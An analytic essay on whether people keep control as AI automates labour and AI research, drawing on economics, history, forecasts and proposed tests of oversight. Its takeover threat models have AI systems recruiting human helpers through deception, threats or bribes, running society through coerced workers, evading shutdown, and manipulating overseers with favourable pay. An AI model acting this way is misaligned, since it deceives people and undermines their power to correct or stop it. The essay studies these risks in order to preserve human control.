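AI might move quickly from adequacy to supremacy. If robots can build factories that make more robots, production could accelerate much as AI research might. Some writers call this an industrial explosion. *The AI Industrial Explosion* contrasts two views of AI's effect on growth. Most economists expect an increase of a few percentage points at best, while people closer to AI development, such as Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, imagine something much more radical.

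AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, part of the same series, estimates a speed limit for growth from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. If machines do all the work, growth depends on how quickly the economy's machines, buildings and power stations can produce another set of themselves, and no longer on the supply of workers. A steel mill needs electricity and ore, the power station needs steel, and so on through every industry. The article finds that physical output would double about once a year, instead of once every few decades.

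If the number of robots doubled every year, a robot workforce that could do an eighth of all physical work would be able to do all of it three years later. Workers who waited until most of their colleagues had lost their jobs would have about a year left to use their leverage.

A country could choose to keep people in its factories and power stations to preserve that leverage. But it would quickly fall behind rivals whose output doubled every year, since theirs would grow 32-fold in five years. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* argues that competition makes such restraint unstable, partly because military power depends on physical output. These estimates cover only how fast production might grow once people are no longer necessary, not when that will be. If Lee is right about hands and repairs, the explosion could be decades away.

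### When dependence gives workers power

Until then, workers can use their position only if they act together. British coal miners went on strike in early 1974, when coal produced most of the country's electricity. The government had already limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week to save coal. It called an election over who governed Britain and lost, and the miners won a large pay rise.

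Ten years later, most of the miners went on strike again, this time over pit closures. Britain still relied heavily on coal, but the government had built up stocks at the power stations and most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working, so the electricity supply held. After a year, the strikers went back without an agreement.

A strike against AI could fail in the same way. Suppose 20 million people keep the whole supply chain running, but 2 million could keep a smaller version of it running. If one worker in ten refused to strike, the machines could keep going. In the Cold Takes post, Karnofsky says AI systems could get people's help by offering them valuable inventions, deceiving or threatening them, or promising to treat them better once AI was in charge. Anything these allies bought for the AI systems would officially belong to people, so the authorities would struggle to detect it. Cotra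 is especially concerned about the stage when AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because a few volunteers or coerced workers could then be enough.

People might also remain necessary only for their bodies. Lee thinks an AI system could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots can replace people, by directing workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what they are told. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. These workers would have a secure role but no control. Plantation owners similarly depended completely on enslaved people and used force to keep them working. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and stay in control while depending on people for important physical tasks.

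### Losing influence without a fight

All of this assumes that the two sides know they are in conflict. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI system seeks power and no one notices a decisive moment.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why governments and markets serve people at all. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. But the systems also have to take people into account because they can't work without human labour and cooperation. A government needs taxes, so it has a reason to educate its workers and keep them healthy. It needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Even a dictator needs people to run the prisons. Kulveit and colleagues think people can easily underestimate how much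 this dependence protects them, because nobody has ever lived without it.

AI could gradually remove the protection people get from being needed. Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from taxes on workers. If a tenth of them stop working in protest, it loses 9% of its revenue. If AI companies later pay 90% of the taxes and workers pay 10%, the same protest reduces revenue by only 1%. Human police may also refuse to act against a crowd that includes their neighbours. Automating the police would remove that check, and an automated force might prevent the crowd from gathering.

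Something similar could happen in markets. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and most of them earn that money by working. If AI takes over the work, companies have less reason to make what people want and more reason to supply other companies run by AI.

In this story, people lose control by handing over decisions to keep up with competitors, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could rely on one institution to correct another. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

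Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well but have little influence, while a growing share of the economy serves purposes nobody chose. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account describes many forces that would reinforce the decline but almost none that would slow it, and that it leaves out resistance. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites broke the machines that threatened their livelihoods, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers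 were. He also expects countries to follow different paths because their laws and institutions differ.

This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or happen everywhere at once, but a weaker reason to expect resistance to succeed. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters won some protections, but they did so while the studios still needed their scripts. Resistance is more likely to work while people still have something to withhold, and in a gradual decline they may not feel the need to resist until they have less to withhold.

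### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already live mostly on money that their citizens don't earn. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, described "rentier states", which receive large payments from abroad, especially for oil. He argued that because these states don't need to tax their citizens, they can be more independent of them, and can afford to buy off some opponents and suppress others. Later scholars summed this up as "no representation without taxation", reversing an old slogan.

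*Intelligence curse* applies the idea to AI. It argues that powerful organisations invest in people because people bring in money and because they can affect who stays in power. Once AI brings in the money, governments and companies lose the first reason to pay for schools and hospitals. In the best case, the world would be like Norway, where oil wealth benefits everyone, but much richer and more unequal. Even then, people without capital would have almost no way to gain influence, because most people's main source of power is their work.

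The evidence from oil is weaker than this comparison suggests. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner accept that most published studies link oil to dictatorship, but find that these studies use conflicting definitions and often unreliable methods. In their own analysis, any such effect is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. That effect also disappears when they correct for survivorship bias, which comes from studying the small monarchies that survived without allowing for those that didn't.

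Oil producers in Latin America, by contrast, became more democratic after the early 1980s, and oil arguably helped pay for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Mexico and Indonesia both became democracies while they were major producers. Smith and Waldner attribute much of the difference between oil producers to political institutions and alliances. If so, a country with strong courts, parties and elections may be able to keep them even when its government no longer needs its workers' taxes.

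But oil states have always needed people for more than taxes. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues and still lost power in 1979. Smith and Waldner quote the sociologist Theda Skocpol's explanation that he had no alliance with any independent social class. A ruler with an automated army and civil service would need such allies much less. Oil states therefore show that democracy can survive when a government has little need for its citizens' taxes, but they don't show whether it would survive if the government didn't need their labour or obedience either.

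### Owners who don't work

Robin Hanson thinks people could do well without being useful. In *Prefer law to values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares a future full of very capable robots to a foreign country where someone might retire. A retiree has few skills to sell and cares more about whether the locals respect the law than about what they value. Hanson argues that if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people, people could live for a long time on what they own, with a "comfortable if not central place" from which to watch.

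In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson adds that people have long used contracts to secure the loyalty of younger generations. He thinks it would be far easier to do this with AI than to prove that every future system will have good values.

Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* develops this into a proposal to let AI systems own property and earn wages. Unlike Salib and Goldstein (2026), who also want to give AI systems economic rights, he doesn't assume that the systems will want to buy anyone's labour. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion. They could change the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would fear being next, and would stop working and investing. AI systems that own property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone.

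In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), interviewer Daniel Filan objects that Alaskans resemble other Americans and do useful work. He argues that AI systems could take everything from people who produce nothing and still respect the property of anyone productive. Assadi replies that newer AI will eventually make today's systems obsolete too, so a system that expects to be useless but still rich one day has a reason to oppose taking property from the useless.

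This is a good reply if many AI systems become obsolete at different times. It fails, as Assadi accepts, if one system gets far ahead of the others, because nobody could threaten it. It also fails if AI systems can keep upgrading themselves and never become obsolete. Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at only 5–10%, so he is much more sceptical than Davidson and Houlden. He works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, so he has a financial interest in continued progress.

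Even if the law held, people would be protected without being in control. Under Assadi's proposal they could own land and companies, but not AI systems. Their share of the world's wealth could also shrink. Suppose all investments double in value every year, and people spend a tenth of their gains while AI systems spend nothing. Each year, people's wealth would grow to 1.9 times what it was, and AI systems' wealth would double. After 14 years, people would be thousands of times richer, but their wealth relative to that of AI systems would have fallen by about half.

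### Owners who lost everything

The historical evidence for Assadi's argument is mixed. His main example of the harm done by seizing property is Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks took over industry and requisitioned grain. Industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest fell by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost more than half their people. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures caused only part of this damage.

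Conquerors have often let the people they conquered keep some property. Under British rule in India, some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Assadi thinks total dispossession is most likely when a much more powerful society suddenly meets a weaker one and the two share no legal system. In Tasmania, British colonists killed many of the Aboriginal people in a short war and sent most of the survivors to a penal settlement.

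The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi, because they shared a legal framework with the people who dispossessed them. They had treaties with the United States and had taken up the modern farming that President Jefferson encouraged. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The federal government drove most of the Cherokee out in 1838 anyway. Assadi blames racism and the government's inability to keep settlers off the land, and argues that the removal hurt the government by making other tribes less willing to negotiate.

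But white Americans did not conclude that they would be next. They went on buying land, building railways and trusting one another's contracts, because everybody could see who was at risk. If AI systems draw an equally clear line between themselves and people, they could take people's property without frightening one another. Hanson's and Assadi's arguments therefore depend on the most important divisions being between mixed groups of people and AI systems. Assadi thinks this is likely if AI develops slowly and becomes part of many human organisations, and he worries that denying rights to AI systems would give them a reason to unite.

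### Which arrangements could last

An arrangement is stable if nobody with the power to end it would gain by doing so. People could be in any of four positions.

| Position of people | What protects their control | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines need them, and they can act together | The threat of a strike | Robots, stockpiles or strike-breakers |
| Machines need them, but they are divided or coerced | Nothing | They have no control to lose |
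| Machines don't need them, but they own property | Very little, since the law protects their income and not their authority | A clear line between people and AI, or one dominant system |
| Machines don't need them, but people command the police, the courts and the power supply | The ability to stop machines that break the law | Rivals who automate these jobs, or officials who approve whatever AI recommends |

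Organised workers can keep control while robots remain clumsy or expensive. That could be a few years if Cotra is right, or several decades if Lee is. Once robots improve, property is a safer source of income than work, but it depends on somebody enforcing the law.

Once machines do most of the work, people therefore stay in control longest where they keep the jobs that involve force and the power to switch machines off. Which jobs people keep matters more than how many. A few thousand soldiers, judges and grid operators might be able to stop an AI system that ten million waiters couldn't. People in such jobs would be dangerously powerful, so voters would need a way to remove them. The people in these jobs would also need to understand enough to know when to act, which becomes much harder if AI gets far beyond human level.

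People are in a good position to set up such institutions now. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that people will enter the age of human-level AI owning the computers and the capital, and doing the physical work that will still be difficult for the first such systems. AI companies could expand much faster by leasing factories and power from their current owners than by building everything themselves. Governments could allow that access only on condition that people remain in command of the police, the courts and the power supply. Imposing such a condition would be much harder after the companies had built their own factories and power stations.

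## What evidence would tell the two views apart

Governments could more easily decide what to demand of AI companies if they learned early which view is right. To learn this, they need observations that are more likely if one view is right than if the other is.

Statisticians measure how strongly an observation favours one view over another with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if the first view is true divided by its probability if the second is. Suppose an AI company moves half the researchers off a project for a year, keeps the computing power the same, and finds that progress doesn't slow down. An official might think this result 60% likely if people are going to lose control and 15% likely if they are going to keep it. The ratio is 60/15, so she should multiply her odds that people will lose control by 4. If she gave loss of control a 25% chance beforehand, her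 odds go from 1 to 3 to 4 to 3, which is a 57% chance. A colleague who started at 5% would end up at 17%.

If progress did slow down, the ratio would be 40/85, or about 0.47, and the official's 25% would fall to 14%.

Now suppose she hears that AI has beaten the best human experts on a famous test. If she had thought this 95% likely on the first view and 90% likely on the second, her confidence in the first view should rise only from 25% to 26%, however impressive the result is.

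### A search for disagreements

Most test scores are of this kind, as people on opposite sides of the debate found when they compared their expectations. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes AI automating AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In July 2025, Kapoor and one of the scenario's authors attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any.

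That November, both groups set out their points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They thought AI might outscore the best people by 2027 or 2028 on every ability test that the leading companies were then using, but they disagreed about what this would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think high scores reveal little about whether AI can do a job, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* team thinks the gap between tests and real work is smaller, and treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence.

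In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues explain why AI test scores can rise so fast without settling which view is right. A computer can score only precisely specified tasks, which are tidier than real work, and a developer can train AI on tasks just like them.

The two groups ended their joint essay by promising to develop measures that would show which future was coming. As of early December 2026, they don't appear to have published any together. The nearest thing is CRUX, a project that Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues announced. Its 17 members, who include Narayanan but none of the *AI 2027* authors, give agents long real-world tasks and closely study what happens.

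In the first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but it forgot where the right login details were, invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, and needed a person to step in once. The test cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was spent on building and submitting the app, and most of the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had approved it.

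Members of the project later ran the test in which researchers rejected two papers that agents had written on their questions. Such tests give a better picture of agents' abilities than scores do. They would also help settle the dispute if each camp wrote down beforehand how likely it thought each result was.

### How the shared expectations have held up

Some of the joint essay's predictions have held up so far. Both groups expected AI to keep failing at ordinary errands, such as booking a flight, in ways a travel agent never would, and inventing a phone number is that sort of failure. They also expected people to be doing most jobs in early 2029, as they still are at the end of 2026.

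Another shared expectation was that in early 2029 AI would not be able to "independently discover new science". This already looks doubtful. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. One could fairly object that a human mathematician took part and that a proof needs no laboratory, but AI still has more than two years to make a discovery without a human collaborator.

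Both groups held this expectation, so its failure would count against both, but more against whichever was surer of it. The *AI 2027* team wrote that they "only barely" agreed with this part of the essay. If they had given such a discovery a 40% chance and Narayanan and Kapoor had given it 10%, the discovery would favour the *AI 2027* team by a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1.

If an AI system proved a famous theorem, that would be evidence about how quickly AI improves, mainly at work that a computer can check. It would be much weaker evidence about control, because a system can prove a theorem whether or not anyone can switch it off.

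Both groups in the essay also predicted that automating parts of AI research would speed up total progress, "but not dramatically so", until AI could do virtually everything that top people can. They expected the parts that were not yet automated to hold it up. Anthropic has since had to decide how large a speedup counts as dramatic.

### When a company's research counts as automated

The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Progress must have reached, or be about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that the speedup came from AI's share of the research rather than from growth in compute or other inputs.

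In early November 2026, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it.

The evidence doesn't settle whether she is right. METR's central estimate of the speed-up is 1.9, with a margin of error that extends well above and below 2. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private estimate in August was just below 2, and that the company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low.

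The second condition is even harder, because it depends on what caused the speed-up. Cotra argues that researchers must be getting an enormous boost from AI.

1. AI improves through better software and larger training runs. If only the software side has sped up, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.
2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If compute and labour matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Improving software 2.5 times as fast then takes 2.5², or about six, times as much labour.
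3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold. Cotra finds the match striking, though people's estimates of their own productivity are unreliable.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become more productive will also want to give them more compute. He uses a similar formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose software improves 2.5 times as fast as before. If research compute has stayed on its old trend, AI must have multiplied the value of labour by 5.3. If the company has 2.8 times the research compute expected from that trend, AI need only have multiplied the value of labour by 2.3, and the extra compute accounts for as much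 of the acceleration as AI does. Tadepalli concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's guess of about 80%.

The same speed-up fits both accounts, so watching it continue won't show which is right. To tell them apart, a company would have to change one input and hold the other constant, as in the official's example. The answer matters for control because governments can count chips. If Tadepalli is right, limiting research compute, which he favours, would slow self-improvement considerably.

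### What forecasts can add

Before the workshop, the Forecasting Research Institute had done a similar search for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, to look for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

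One of the best questions the two groups found was whether an organisation like METR would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected learning the answer to close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the worried group putting the chance of severe harm to humanity at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. They disagreed mostly about how soon such harm might come, and they could learn little from any event before 2030 about the decades after it.

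The institute has since started a regular survey of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which tracks how their forecasts change. The institute doesn't seem to have asked opponents again to search for the results that would change their views.

The most dramatic recent forecast came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

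Treating the forecast as further evidence of runaway improvement would be a mistake, because Lifland and colleagues name METR's study of Anthropic as the biggest single reason they changed their minds. Suppose the official gives that study a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises her probability from 25% to 57%. If she then multiplies her odds by 4 again because of the forecast, she will reach 84% by counting much of the same evidence twice.

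The dates also depend heavily on the method. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent trend in a straight line and got July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the model's parameters. They extended Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity and got mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate, they got February 2027.

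Their earlier forecasts moved in both directions. When *AI 2027* came out, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, saw an even chance that by 2028 AI could do virtually everything a top person can. By the time of the joint essay, he had moved that date to 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he later brought forward the date by which he expected AI to replace a company's software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

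In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. The group now takes METR's study to imply a speedup of that size. It deserves credit for publishing a number that could embarrass it, but having been so surprised in November, it may be surprised again in February, in either direction.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities forecast in the AI 2027 scenario were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. However, METR's figures would put AI's contribution to AI research five months ahead of the scenario.

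Forecasts are more useful if both camps publish them before the evidence arrives. Anyone can then calculate the likelihood ratio from the probabilities each camp gave to the result, and neither camp can falsely claim to have expected it all along.

### Seven tests

The share of AI research that AI does is limited evidence for either view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls such measures the most direct evidence about acceleration, but warns that companies may need more automation just to keep up their present pace. The share is also a poor guide to control, since Narayanan and Kapoor too expect AI to take over research tasks, with people moving into supervising it.

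*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) examines how automation affects the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check more work and giving them better tools. It could also widen the gap by producing more work than researchers can check, or by leaving them out of practice. The paper's 14 proposed measures include a count of AI systems' attempts to subvert research, a list of what AI may do without approval, and the share of AI-produced work found to be faulty at each level of human checking.

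The table applies the same approach to the wider dispute. The results in the last column are illustrative, and both sides would need to agree on exact figures in advance.

| Test | If people lose control | If people stay in charge | Latest reading | A result that would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress per unit of compute as researchers leave | Holds steady or rises | Falls | No published trial; Anthropic sped up with its researchers still there | A year at the same pace with half the researchers |
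| Generation time | Shrinks to weeks, then days | Stays at months because of training and checks | Months for a new training method | Three generations, each taking half as long as the last |
| Lag before others match a leading model | Grows if one system runs away; stays short if the danger is easy copying | Stays short, and defenders keep up | About three months for the best open-weight model, longer on secret tests | A leader two years ahead at the old pace of progress |
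| Breaches per agent-hour as ability rises | The rate rises, or each breach does more harm | Total harm falls | No common count; about 700 agents joined one attack in July 2026 | A clear trend in harm over three generations of models in real use |
| Share of AI decisions people can reverse | Falls as people delegate more | Stays high | No public figure found | Staff fail to undo one decision in ten in surprise drills |
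| Human hours per unit of chip output | Falls close to zero | Levels off | No public figure found; Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI | A chip factory and its suppliers run for months with nobody on site |
| Pay for supervising AI | Falls, or goes to people who only approve | Rises for people whose corrections improve results | No public figure found | Five years of rising pay while supervisors still catch errors that AI misses |

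The lag between developers is better evidence about which of two dangers is more likely than about which of the two views is right. A growing lag would point to Yudkowsky's fear of one system racing ahead, and a short lag would point to Moravec's fear of many systems about as clever as people. Measuring the lag in progress is better than measuring it in days, because a few months matter more when AI is improving faster.

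The rate of breaches is hard to measure because breaches are rare. If agents work for n hours without a breach, and breaches are independent, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n per hour. A thousand agents that ran day and night for 30 days without a breach would put the rate below about four per million hours. At that rate, a million agents running day and night would still commit almost a hundred breaches a day. Real agents also copy one another's cheating, so their breaches aren't independent. And we can learn little about how a model behaves at work from hours in which it suspects a test.

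Supervisors' pay could also be misleading evidence, because an AI might recommend high salaries for the operators who keep it switched on, as Good imagined. A well-paid supervisor is evidence for the niche argument only if she sometimes overrules the AI, the AI complies, and the result is better. If AI took a clear lead in the forecasting tests, it would be harder to believe that supervisors' corrections add much.

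Several of these tests measure whether people can still correct AI, and several measure whether AI still needs people, so their results could conflict. If chip factories ran without workers but people could still reverse every important decision, people would have lost their leverage as workers but kept control by other means. Chan and colleagues recommend reading their measures together. They would worry most if companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions while more of its work turned out to be faulty.

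### Evidence that comes too late

Some of these results would arrive too late for people to act on them. Once chip factories and their suppliers can run with nobody on site, a strike can no longer stop them. The test of generation time has a similar flaw. If three generations take six months, three months and six weeks, the pattern is visible after ten and a half months. If each generation kept taking half as long as the last, the next three would take less than six weeks in total.

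Publication takes time as well. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models in November, almost four months later. At twice the old pace, that delay covers progress that would once have taken more than seven months. Anthropic's redactions also meant that outsiders had to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. The joint essay calls for more openness. It gives conflicting views on whether an intelligence explosion is likely, but it argues that a secret one could be catastrophic and that companies should quickly report their progress and safety incidents. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies give the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence.

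Inconclusive evidence can be enough to justify a slowdown. Suppose a six-month slowdown does 1 unit of harm, and would prevent 10 units if the first view is right and none if it is wrong. The slowdown is worthwhile once the chance that the first view is right passes 10%. The sceptical colleague, who puts that chance at 5%, would oppose it. After a result with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the first view, he would put the chance at 17% and should support the slowdown, although he would still think the first view was probably wrong.

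He would need that result while a slowdown could still help, so tests that companies can run now are more useful. A large AI company could take half the researchers off one project, hold its supply of chips constant, and have an outside auditor compare the results with those of a similar project that kept its staff. A company could also pick a hundred of its AI agents' decisions at random next week, ask staff to reverse them, and count how many they managed to undo.
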